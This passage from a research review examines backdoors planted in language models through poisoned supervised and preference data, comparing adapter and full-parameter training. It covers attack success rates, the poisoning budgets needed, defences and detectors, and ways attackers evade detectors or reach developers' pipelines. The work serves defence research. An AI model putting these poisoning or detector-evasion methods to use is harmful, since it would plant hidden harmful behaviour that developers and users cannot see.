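If low rank limits drift in much the same way as the KL penalty, removing the penalty should increase drift and attack success less for the adapter than for full-parameter training. A fifth run would train every weight, with the penalty adjusted until the policy drifts as far on plain prompts as the adapter does without a penalty. If the backdoor is still weaker in the adapter, restricting the directions in which the weights can change weakens it beyond the effect of reduced drift. If the two backdoors are equally strong, the amount of drift is probably enough to explain any difference among the first four runs.

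## Do defences tested on adapters work on fully trained models?

Fine-tuning on clean data usually removes a backdoor less well through an adapter than with full-parameter training, although full-parameter training often fails too. Detection methods are harder to compare because several of them analyse the adapter itself, which a fully trained model doesn't have.

A test of clean fine-tuning involves separate choices about how to train the attacker's data into the weights and how the defender trains afterwards. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, which came out before *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors by training every weight, then tried to remove them with both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Luong and Chen (2026) reused those results in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* and added results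 for modified adapters. Of the studies described earlier, Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor with full-parameter SFT and then ran PPO through an adapter, while *Watch Out for the Lifespan* used adapters throughout.

| Backdoor planted by | Removal through an adapter | Removal by training every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (federated learning) | Empty |
| Every weight | Zhao and colleagues; Luong and Chen; Sanderson and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |

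The empty cell is the case where someone downloads a model with a poisoned adapter merged into it, then trains every weight on clean data. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) may have tested this. The paper reports planting a backdoor through an adapter and removing the backdoor by further training, but doesn't specify which weights that training changed.

None of these studies tests the same backdoor in all four combinations. Researchers running a low-cost poisoning experiment would normally plant and remove the backdoor through adapters, while a large developer might train every weight both times. These cases differ in both how the backdoor is planted and how it is removed, so a defence result from one is weak evidence about the other.

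### Clean training on poisoned classifiers

Zhao and colleagues worked with classifiers, not preference-trained chat models. They first trained every weight of BERT, RoBERTa or LLaMA 7B on poisoned data from a task similar to the user's, with the rare word "mn" as the trigger. For example, they used IMDB film reviews to attack a model that the user would later train on SST-2, another set of film reviews. They then trained each model on the user's clean data, updating either all the weights or only a rank-8 adapter.

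The attack worked more than 95% of the time before clean training. The table shows how often it worked afterwards, as a percentage of test inputs with the trigger. CR contains customer reviews, and CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The last column gives the results for Luong and Chen's modified adapter.

| Task | Model | Every weight | LoRA | Modified LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
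| SST-2 | BERT | 77.63 | 99.70 | 7.48 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 13.75 | 99.74 | 6.49 |
| SST-2 | LLaMA | 33.66 | 100 | 2.31 |
| CR | BERT | 43.17 | 92.58 | 2.70 |
| CR | RoBERTa | 46.08 | 99.93 | 7.28 |
| CR | LLaMA | 99.58 | 100 | 4.37 |
| CoLA | BERT | 99.62 | 100 | 4.85 |
| CoLA | RoBERTa | 99.86 | 100 | 5.69 |
| CoLA | LLaMA | 100 | 100 | 30.24 |

Ordinary LoRA left the backdoor almost intact every time. Full-parameter training weakened it in five of the nine cases, but not on LLaMA with customer reviews or on any model with CoLA. It also failed on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, where the attack still worked 98.57% of the time on SST-2.

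The outcome of full-parameter training also depends on what the attacker knew. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, clean training of every weight cut attack success on LLaMA to 14.19% when the attacker had used IMDB, but attack success was still 99.67% when the attacker had used SST-2 itself. A defender wouldn't normally know which case applied, so they can't rely on full-parameter training to remove a backdoor, even where it has worked before.

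The learning rate may account for part of LoRA's failure. Zhao and colleagues report that, of the settings they varied, only the learning rate noticeably affected attack success. They used rates between 0.00002 and 0.002 for different methods but don't list the rate for each.

The adapters did learn the task. According to Luong and Chen, the poisoned LLaMA classified 51% of SST-2 reviews correctly before clean training, about the same as guessing, and 96% after clean training with LoRA. As in the earlier attack experiments, though, learning this task may take a much smaller change than breaking the link between a trigger and a label.

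These results may not hold for chat models. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a clean reward model deactivated a backdoor installed by full-parameter training, even though PPO updated only an adapter. In other chat models, backdoors have survived large-scale safety training.

Sun, Cong and colleagues tried to remove an adapter-planted backdoor from Llama 2 7B with 2,500 clean film reviews of each type. The trigger was a fixed sentence that made the model call any review positive.

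| Removal method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.88 | 100 |
| Fine-mixing | 96.12 | 7.20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.92 | 9.80 |
| DPO | 64.56 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor far more effectively in Sun, Cong and colleagues' tests than ordinary LoRA did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If Sun, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned through an adapter, then a backdoor planted by an adapter may be easier to overwrite than one planted by full-parameter training. If they trained every weight, the result may only confirm that full-parameter fine-tuning sometimes removes backdoors. The attacks also differed in other ways.

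The DPO result is less useful than it looks, because the defender must already know the trigger to train the model to prefer normal answers on text that contains it. The training also reduced accuracy to 65% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

Fine-mixing blends the poisoned weights with those of the clean pretrained model and then trains on clean data. Zhao and colleagues tested it with full-parameter training and with LoRA, and which worked better depended on the model. On Vicuna, attack success after the defence was 6.49% with full-parameter training and 43.12% with LoRA. On MPT, another 7B model, LoRA did slightly better, at 9.68% against 12.87%.

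### When is an update large enough to override a backdoor?

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails because its updates are too small and point in unhelpful directions, not because their rank is low. They analyse a single layer that turns an input into one score per label. The poisoned weights are $W$, and clean training adds $s\,\Delta W$ to them, where $\Delta W=BA$ and $s=\alpha/r$. Let $x$ be a clean input and $x_t$ the same input with the trigger, both scaled to length 1.

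The vector $c$ has 1 in the position of the correct label, −1 in that of the attacker's label and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the scores by $c$ gives the margin by which the correct label wins. On the triggered input, the margin is

$$M=c^\top W x_t+s\,c^\top\Delta W\,x_t$$

The backdoor works when $M$ is negative. Write $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ for the spectral norms of $W$ and $\Delta W$. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any input, and $c$ has length $\sqrt2$, so $W$ can move the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Delta W$ by at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma_\Delta$. Three fractions describe how much of these limits each effect uses:

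- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is how strongly the poisoned weights push the triggered input towards the attacker's label.
- $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is how strongly the update pushes the clean input towards the correct label.
- $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is the most by which adding the trigger can change the update's push.

The update's push on the triggered input is at least its push on the clean input minus the largest possible effect of the trigger. With $\rho_{\text{eff}}=\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}$, this gives

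$$M\ge\sqrt2\,\big(-\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}+s\,\rho_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_\Delta\big)$$

If $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is positive, the right-hand side is above zero, and the correct label wins, whenever

$$s>s^*=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

The paper's theorem mistakenly assumes that the backdoor's strength is at least $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, when the proof requires it to be at most $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. Defining $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ as the backdoor's exact strength fixes the argument.

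Suppose $\sigma_{\text{pre}}=20$, $\sigma_\Delta=0.5$, $\rho_{\text{bd}}=0.3$, $\rho_{\text{cl}}=0.4$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}}=0.1$. Then $\rho_{\text{eff}}=0.3$ and

$$s^*=\frac{0.3}{0.3}\times\frac{20}{0.5}=40$$

With rank 8 and alpha 16, the scaling factor $s$ is 2, and the formula guarantees only that the margin is at least −8.1, so the backdoor could still work. At $s=50$ the guaranteed margin is +2.1, so the backdoor no longer works. If the trigger has more influence on the update, with $\rho_{\text{tr}}=0.25$, the value of $s$ above which the margin is guaranteed to be positive doubles from 40 to 80.

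The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. An update with this spectral norm can move the triggered input's margin by at most $\sqrt2\,s\,\sigma_\Delta$, so removing the backdoor in this example requires an $s$ of just over 12. Between that value and 40, the result depends on the update's direction.

The formula doesn't include rank, so even a rank-1 update can override the backdoor if it is large enough and points the right way. Luong and Chen tested this by training an ordinary adapter on the backdoored LLaMA and then multiplying its update by larger and larger factors. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then fell sharply. Scaling didn't change the adapter's directions, so the backdoor can't have persisted because of low rank. But very large factors, such as 128, also reduced clean accuracy.

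The theory doesn't yet explain why full-parameter training removes more backdoors. Its proof doesn't rely on $\Delta W$ having low rank, so the same threshold applies to a full-parameter update, with $s=1$. Luong and Chen show that LoRA updates have much smaller spectral norms than the original weights, but they don't measure full-parameter updates, which also tend to leave a model close to its starting weights. A useful test would be to measure $\sigma_\Delta$ in the fully trained RoBERTa and BERT models, where attack success on SST-2 ended at 14% and 78%. The theory also covers only one linear layer, whereas small changes in many layers of a real model can add up.

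Their modified method, RoRA, makes three changes to LoRA:

1. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself.
2. It adds a penalty when the adapter's directions overlap with those of the original weights, which may include the backdoor's.
3. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its spectral norm matches that of the original weights.

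The first change accounted for much of the reduction in attack success. On SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, it lowered attack success on its own to 10.34% on RoBERTa and 22.99% on LLaMA, compared with 13.42% and 77.45% for the penalty alone. RoRA was less effective against a fixed-sentence trigger on CoLA, where the attack still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

The comparison favours RoRA somewhat, because its figures are the best of several runs while those for LoRA and full-parameter training come from Zhao and colleagues' paper. But the gap between 100% and 2% is too large for this to explain. Other low-rank methods also reduced attack success more than full-parameter training did on BERT with SST-2. PiSSA, one of the LoRA variants in Lee and colleagues' comparison, left it at 42.57%, compared with 77.63% for full-parameter training. On LLaMA, though, PiSSA left it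 at 98.68%.

Given these results, we can't safely assume that a model trained through an adapter will keep its backdoor. When clean LoRA training fails to remove one, the cause may be the particular training recipe rather than adapters in general.

### Detectors that read an adapter's weights

Most weight-based detectors are meant for people who download adapters from public sites and want to check them without running them. Sun, Cong and colleagues built a dataset of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network, PEFTGuard, to tell them apart. PEFTGuard multiplies $B$ by $A$ for each adapted matrix, stacks the products and classifies the stack. For Llama 2 7B with adapters on the query and value matrices, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

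The method identified at least 98% of the adapters correctly in the main tests. Because the product $BA$ has the same shape at every rank, a classifier trained on rank-256 adapters also worked at other ranks. Its accuracy was at least 98.6% from rank 8 to rank 1,024 and 96% at rank 2,048, which is half the maximum. The method therefore doesn't need the update to be very low-rank, which is mildly encouraging for using it on fully trained models.

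When the classifier was trained on only one type of attack, its accuracy on the other types was usually between 50% and 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Training on three types and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on an unseen fourth type to between 90% and 95%.

The other failure involved AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA adapters. An AUC of 0 means it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Changing the adapter method completely reversed the signal, so changing to full-parameter training might too, but Sun, Cong and colleagues didn't test any fully trained models.

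A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters identified all of them correctly, although the attack succeeded only 11% of the time on those adapters. PEFTGuard may therefore detect the effects of training on a particular poisoned dataset, even when that training doesn't produce a working backdoor. This would be useful for screening, but it would make it harder to predict how well the detector will work on new data.

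The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, described earlier, summarises each attention update in five numbers. It needs new labelled examples for each model family, and they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The most informative number for Qwen was how concentrated the update was in its main direction. For Gemma it was how even the update's singular values were, and for Llama it was how extreme its largest entries were.

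The same numbers would mean something different for a full-parameter update. The concentration measure divides the largest singular value by the sum of all of them. If an adapter's update has one singular value of 10 and 15 of size 1, its concentration is 10/25, or 0.40. If full-parameter training produces the same 16 values plus 4,080 more of 0.05 each, the sum rises to 229 and the concentration falls to 0.04, although the main direction is just as strong.

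A cut-off learned from adapters would probably miss the fully trained model. Squaring the singular values first makes the measure differ much less between the two, at 0.87 for the adapter and 0.80 for the fully trained model. The cut-off would still need recalibrating, and storing 100 fully trained 7B models takes 1.4 TB at 2 bytes per weight, in addition to the compute needed to train them.

Both detectors also rely on the attacker either not trying to evade them or weakening the attack by doing so. Sun, Cong and colleagues altered poisoned adapters to evade PEFTGuard. One alteration got all of them past the detector without harming clean accuracy, but average attack success fell from nearly 100% to 46%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to evade detection by spreading the update over more directions. Full-parameter training might spread the update this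 way even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

### What remains after merging

Merging an adapter adds the scaled product $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to the original weights and discards the two factors. A defender who has the exact base model can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the scaled product. The defender can't recover $B$ and $A$ themselves, because many pairs have the same product. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves it unchanged. The detectors described above can still use the singular values and main directions, since these are properties of the product.

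Rounding the merged weights makes the recovered update less accurate. In the common bfloat16 format, the storable numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the adapter changes a weight of that size by less than 0.00006, the merged weight rounds back to its original value. Smaller weights have finer spacing, so more of their changes survive. The recovered matrix will usually no longer be exactly low-rank, but strong directions in the update should still stand out.

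Without the base model, a defender can't tell which part of the merged weights came from the adapter. Even Shuttleworth and colleagues' "intruder dimensions", the strong new directions that LoRA often adds, are defined by comparison with the original matrix. Using the wrong base causes a similar problem. If a developer starts from a public model, runs clean SFT and then runs poisoned DPO, subtracting the public model gives the combined change from both stages, so the defender needs to subtract the SFT model to isolate the change from DPO.

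Subtracting the earlier weights to isolate what training changed is easier in preference poisoning than for someone who downloads a suspicious model. The developer trained on the poisoned data, so they can keep the model from just before that stage, which DPO and PPO already need as a reference. The subtraction works equally well after full-parameter training, but the result then contains the changes to every weight, including changes unrelated to the poison.

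According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), *Watch the Weights* subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main singular directions of the difference in each layer, and monitors how strongly each new prompt activates them. The method blocked up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false alarm rate below 1%, on a set of LoRA backdoors and on models poisoned through RLHF.

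This is the closest of these detection results to preference poisoning. If the RLHF models were trained on every weight, it would also show that one weight-based method works for both kinds of training. Computing the rank of each weight difference would show whether they were, as it would for Rando and Tramèr's models. "Up to 100%" is the best case, so the results for the individual RLHF models matter more than it does.

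### Detectors that read activations or behaviour

*LoRAScan* (2026) looks for triggered prompts while the model is running. It monitors the output of $A$, the adapter's first matrix, which reduces each input to a few numbers, and flags prompts that produce unusual spikes. In a test on 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts, it rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of the clean ones.

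The method can't work in this form on a fully trained model, which has no matrix $A$. A defender with the base model could instead use the main singular directions of the difference between its weights and the fine-tuned model's, much as *Watch the Weights* does. But a full-parameter update to a 4,096-wide matrix can have 4,096 directions, compared with only eight for a rank-8 adapter, and the backdoor might not be among the strongest.

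Comparing the activations of two complete models avoids this problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Translating the average difference into words often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". Adding the average difference to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles its fine-tuning data.

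The study covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that could see the method's results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models. The study groups its main results by behaviour and model, not by whether the training used an adapter or changed every weight. The method needs only the two sets of activations, so it can be used on both adapters and fully trained models.

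Poisoned preference data may leave a much fainter trace than the fine-tuning data in the study. Those models had learned narrow subjects, and mixing unrelated text into their training data mostly removed the signal. A preference dataset with a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 5% is at least 95% clean. This problem would affect both full-parameter and adapter training, though not necessarily equally.

A precise trigger can also hide a backdoor from methods that compare activations on ordinary text. In the earlier linear example, the update $ut^\top$ has no effect on an input that contains none of the trigger direction $t$. If ordinary text contains none of $t$, the average activation difference would be zero even with the backdoor at full strength. Subtracting the weights would still reveal $ut^\top$. Real backdoors often respond to phrases that resemble the trigger, so an activation method may still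 detect some difference.

The method in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* avoids this by running both models on prompts that contain the trigger. It converts their activations into a large set of features, most of them inactive on any one prompt, and ranks them by how much they change between the models. This helps a researcher understand a known backdoor, but a defender looking for an unknown one doesn't have the trigger.

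It also treats every difference between the two models as an effect of the backdoor. That is reasonable if the fine-tuning changed little else, but not after a full round of preference training on mostly clean data. Subtracting the same change measured on prompts without the trigger would remove much of the general effect of training.

The published scores can't show whether the weight-based or the activation-based method works better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that *Watch the Weights* is scored on how many triggered prompts it catches, while the activation-based method is scored on how well an agent describes a model with no backdoor.

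Defences that use only a model's inputs and outputs should carry over most easily. Lelle's behavioural detector, for example, needs no access to the weights, although its alarm threshold was set using adapters. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on both adapter-trained and fully trained models. They trained a copy of the poisoned classifier on clean inputs with random labels. The copy's confidence fell on ordinary inputs but stayed high on inputs containing the trigger, so they rejected any input on which its confidence exceeded about 70%.

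They trained this filter in several ways and put it in front of BERT classifiers that had already been through clean training on SST-2. The figures are attack success rates for the rare-word trigger:

| How they trained the filter | Fully trained classifier | LoRA classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 77.63 | 99.70 |
| Every weight | 0.95 | 3.63 |
| LoRA | 6.67 | 15.40 |

The filter protected both classifiers, however it was trained. The fully trained version of the filter caught the most triggered inputs but also rejected more clean ones. On the fully trained classifier, it reduced clean accuracy from 93.06% to 89.67%, while the LoRA version of the filter reduced it to 91.15%.

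This is good evidence that a defence can transfer when it examines the input rather than the model that answers. But this defence relies on a classifier's confidence in a fixed set of labels, which has no direct equivalent in a chat model's open-ended answers.

### Filtering data with an adapter's gradients

A developer can also try to find the poisoned records before the final training run. One way is to compute each record's gradient, the change it would make to the weights, and look for records whose gradients conflict with those of trusted examples or form an unusual group. Computing gradients for an adapter takes much less storage than computing them for every weight, but the two methods may flag different records.

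The similarity between two records' gradients in one layer depends partly on how similar the layer's inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ are. As in the tangent kernel described earlier, this input similarity is $x_i^\top x_j$ in full-parameter training and $x_i^\top A^\top A\,x_j$ in a new adapter, apart from a scaling factor. The $r$ random rows of $A$ give a noisy estimate of the full-parameter similarity. For two perpendicular inputs, whose cosine similarity is 0, the estimate from eight rows has a standard deviation of about 0.35, which is too noisy for a filter that uses one layer.

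Averaging over layers greatly reduces the error. Llama 2 7B has 224 attention and feed-forward matrices, each with its own random $A$. If the matrices counted equally and their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the averaged error would fall to about 0.02. Scores from a new adapter on every matrix could therefore agree closely with scores from the full gradients of the same matrices.

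Adapter gradients leave out any signal in weights that have no adapter, which usually include the word embeddings. A rare trigger word may have its own row in the embeddings, and only records that contain the word produce a gradient in that row. Full-parameter gradients could therefore make such records easy to spot.

The scores may also diverge during training. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Suppose that, after the same number of steps, the gap between the implicit rewards for a poisoned pair has reached 4 under full-parameter training but only 0.5 in a slower adapter. The factors are then 0.018 and 0.38, so the pair's gradient would be 21 times larger in the adapter, all else being equal. A filter that flags large gradients, with a cut-off chosen on the adapter, could miss the same pair under full-parameter training.

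Another reason for caution is that the records Pathmanathan and colleagues selected by reward gap for their attack differed greatly from model to model. Changing the training method on a single model may have a smaller effect. An easy check would be to score the same poisoned dataset with adapter-trained and fully trained versions of one model, then count how many poisoned records appear near the top of each list.

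The defence can transfer even if the two lists differ, because a deleted record can't affect any later training run. Suppose a developer deletes the 425 records with the highest adapter scores from the dataset of 42,500 comparisons, and these include 190 of the 212 poisoned records. The developer loses 235 clean records, about 0.6% of the total, and the poisoning rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' adapter experiments, a rate of 0.1% had no consistent effect. To find out whether 0.05% is also low enough for full-parameter training, the developer would have to train every weight on the filtered data and measure attack success.

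## What has been shown in full-parameter post-training pipelines?

Poisoned preference data can plant a backdoor when DPO updates every weight. After Sanderson and colleagues reversed a random 2% of the preference pairs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with every harmful test prompt that contained the trigger. Developers of open models mostly seem to train every weight at this stage too, but they use much lower learning rates, so the 2% figure may not apply to their models.

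### Which developers train every weight?

The best-documented case is Tülu 3, a set of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* lists the commands that produced the models. The DPO commands for all three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) switch LoRA off. The SFT commands don't mention LoRA, but Ai2's *Supervised finetuning (SFT)* page shows that it is off by default. The RLVR commands don't mention it either, so that stage probably also trained every weight.

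*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes the clearest case of full-parameter post-training among 2026 models, a family of Hebrew models with up to 24 billion weights. The developers used full-parameter training for DPO. They then trained the reasoning versions with GRPO at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which suggests they trained every weight in that stage too.

The evidence for Ai2's later models is less direct. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same three stages as Tülu 3 and uses the same code base for reinforcement learning. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also uses that code base for DPO, with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is normal for full-parameter training but very low for an adapter.

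Not every open developer trains all the weights. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a rank-32 adapter with DPO, which saved memory. DPO improved the 8B model moderately but made almost no difference to the larger ones, so the larger models were released without it. Poisoned preference pairs could therefore have affected only the 8B model.

| Model | Weights trained in DPO | DPO learning rate |
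|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | All | 0.0000005 |
| Tülu 3 70B and 405B | All | 0.0000002 |
| Dicta-LM 3.0 | All | 0.0000005 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Probably all | 0.000001 |
| Hermes 3 8B | Rank-32 adapter | 0.000003 |

By the ten-to-one rule, Hermes 3's adapter learning rate corresponds to a full-parameter rate of 0.0000003, close to Tülu 3's. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained their adapters at about five times Hermes 3's rate, and Fu and colleagues at 100 times. Their experiments may therefore overestimate how easily an attacker could poison a developer's model, even one trained with an adapter.

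### Where an attacker could reach these pipelines

In Tülu 3, poisoned preferences would act mainly through DPO. Ai2 also trained a reward model on the preference data, but the RLVR commands multiply its score by zero and reward only answers that pass the automatic check. Rando and Tramèr's attack on the reward model would therefore not work in the RLVR stage. The reward model may still have some influence, because Ai2 appears to have used it to initialize the value model.

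GRPO resists preference poisoning when its rewards are rule-based, which is why Sanderson and colleagues argue that it is essentially robust. But GRPO can also use a learned reward model, as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and an attacker could poison such a model.

A dishonest annotator would also have less opportunity to poison Olmo 3's reasoning models. For each prompt in their DPO data, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. Nobody compared the two, so there was no judgement to corrupt. An attacker would need to change the prompts, the models that write the responses or the finished dataset.

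Poisoned data can also spread from one developer to another. Dicta-LM's developers sampled 150,000 pairs from a public Tülu 3 preference dataset of nearly 300,000 and translated them into Hebrew, so their final data was half English and half Hebrew. A poisoned record in that dataset would have had at least an even chance of being selected. The developers compared the original preferred response with a new one for only 15% of their data, so most reversed labels would have remained. Translation might have altered the trigger in the Hebrew copies, but not in the English ones.

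### When an adapter experiment is the realistic one

Companies that customise models for many clients have a stronger reason to use adapters, because one copy of the base model can serve all of them. Thinking Machines, for example, launched its training service, Tinker, as a way to train LoRA adapters. Poisoning a Tinker customer's data would target an adapter, so experiments with adapters are the right test of that attack.

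In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through Tinker. They used supervised training, not preference training. Two poisoned examples, mixed with 200 clean ones, taught the model to refuse harmless requests that included a certain date. The attack worked 16% of the time on average when the poisoned examples were chosen at random, and 72% of the time with a pair found through a search guided by 200 training runs.

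They also used full-parameter training to plant a backdoor in a shopping agent built on Qwen3-4B. The backdoor was meant to make the agent buy a particular expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers. The attack again used two poisoned examples and succeeded on 91% of 100 test requests. The best of 750 random pairs reached 84%. This shows that full-parameter training can plant a backdoor with very few examples, but the agent and Kimi-K2.5 experiments differ too much to support a comparison between adapters and full-parameter training.

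The choice of poisoned examples could easily distort a comparison between adapters and full-parameter training. In Muhamed and colleagues' main experiments, which used adapters on Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they poisoned. A set that works well with an adapter may not work well with full-parameter training, so a fair comparison requires testing several sets with both methods.

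Ai2 trained every weight in Tülu 3, but it reports in its public code repository, *open instruct*, that LoRA essentially matched full-parameter training in most cases, though it sometimes fell behind on long, complex answers. LoRA worked best for Ai2 with a rank of about 256 and a learning rate of 0.0002.

### Poisoning DPO with every weight trained

Besides the PPO attacks described earlier, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned SFT and DPO together in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained every weight in both stages, so the DPO experiments are a rare test of preference poisoning where full-parameter training is confirmed.

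The SFT data contained 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. To poison one of these refusal examples, the researchers added the trigger sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For DPO, they used the same trigger and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In both stages, they chose which examples to poison at random. They tested each model on 250 harmful requests and counted the attack as successful each time the model complied.

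These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B. The percentages in the first two columns refer to datasets of very different sizes, so the third column gives the approximate number of poisoned records:

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned records | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 448 | 100 |
| None | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8 |
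| None | 2% | 850 | 100 |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages to get a total "budget", and conclude that splitting 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all in DPO. Counting records makes the split look even better, because it needs about 30% fewer. But the difference between 92.8% and 100% is small enough that it could come from variation between training runs.

They also describe poisoning 2% of the SFT data and 0.5% of the DPO data as a larger total budget that gives a weaker attack. But this setting poisons fewer records, 303 instead of 448. The weaker result may only mean that the attacker poisoned too few DPO pairs.

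### How does this compare with poisoning DPO through an adapter?

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same preference data, batch size and usual value of $\beta$, but trained rank-8 adapters:

| | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | Rank-8 adapter | All |
| Learning rate | 0.0000141 | 0.000005 |
| Epochs | 2–5 | 1 |
| Random poison needed | 4–5% | 1.5–2% |
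| Models | Three 7B models | Qwen3 1.7B |
| Measure | Change in harmfulness score | Share of requests answered |

In these studies, full-parameter training needed less than half as much poison and fewer passes over the data, but the learning rates could explain much of the difference. By the earlier estimate, Pathmanathan and colleagues' adapter makes the same first change as full-parameter training would at a learning rate of 0.0000007, and Sanderson and colleagues used a rate seven times as high. The studies also differ in their models, triggers and measures of success, so the comparison doesn't show that full-parameter training is inherently easier to poison.

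The same problem arises when applying the full-parameter result to real developers. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives an approximate upper limit on how far Adam can move a weight:

- Sanderson and colleagues: 2,656 steps × 0.000005 = 0.0133
- Dicta-LM 3.0: 1,806 steps × 0.0000005 = 0.0009

Sanderson and colleagues' training could move each weight about 15 times as far as Dicta-LM's. The learning rate fell during both runs, which reduces these distances by similar amounts. A developer using Dicta-LM's settings might therefore need more poisoned data before the backdoor appeared.

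On the other hand, a larger dataset contains more poisoned records at the same poisoning rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that also held for DPO, the 638 pairs that reached 92.8% here might be enough even in Dicta-LM's dataset of 260,000 pairs, where they would make up only 0.25%. But the paper's fine-tuning experiments used supervised training, so they don't show whether this applies to preference pairs.

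*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also uses full-parameter DPO to train chosen behaviours into models with about 1 billion weights. Some runs include examples of the behaviour in the main DPO stage, as a poisoned preference dataset would, while others add them afterwards. The paper's main conclusion is that the training method strongly affects how well interpretability tools work on the resulting models. None of its models used LoRA, so it can't show whether adapters make a hidden behaviour easier to find.

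### Does a later stage erase the backdoor or only hide it?

Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT and found that full-parameter DPO on clean data suppressed it almost completely, as did PPO on clean data. They conclude that both stages deactivate the backdoor without removing it, because the attack's success rate rises sharply when they also poison the later stage.

That result doesn't establish their conclusion, because poisoned DPO data reinforce the backdoor from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether a suppressed backdoor can return. A better test is to plant a backdoor in SFT, run clean DPO and then try to revive the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, using a final PPO stage with a reward model trained on data with 5% poisoned pairs, and the backdoor did not return.

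This doesn't prove that clean DPO erased the backdoor either. After clean DPO the model almost never complied, so some trace of the backdoor could remain in the weights without ever producing a rewarded response. Fine-tuning the model on a few triggered examples would be a more sensitive test. If it relearned the backdoor faster than a model that had never had one, some of the backdoor must have survived.

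A backdoor planted during DPO lasted better and was still visible late in PPO training. However, the reward model in that test was also poisoned, so PPO may have been maintaining the backdoor. Without a run that used a clean reward model, it is unclear how long a DPO backdoor would survive on its own.

Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers with different triggers on Llama 3 8B, one poisoning 1% of the SFT refusals and the other 1% of the DPO pairs. They scored the answers with a clean reward model, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The SFT backdoor had nearly disappeared, even though the DPO data contained poison for a different trigger. So a second attacker doesn't necessarily help the first unless they share a trigger.

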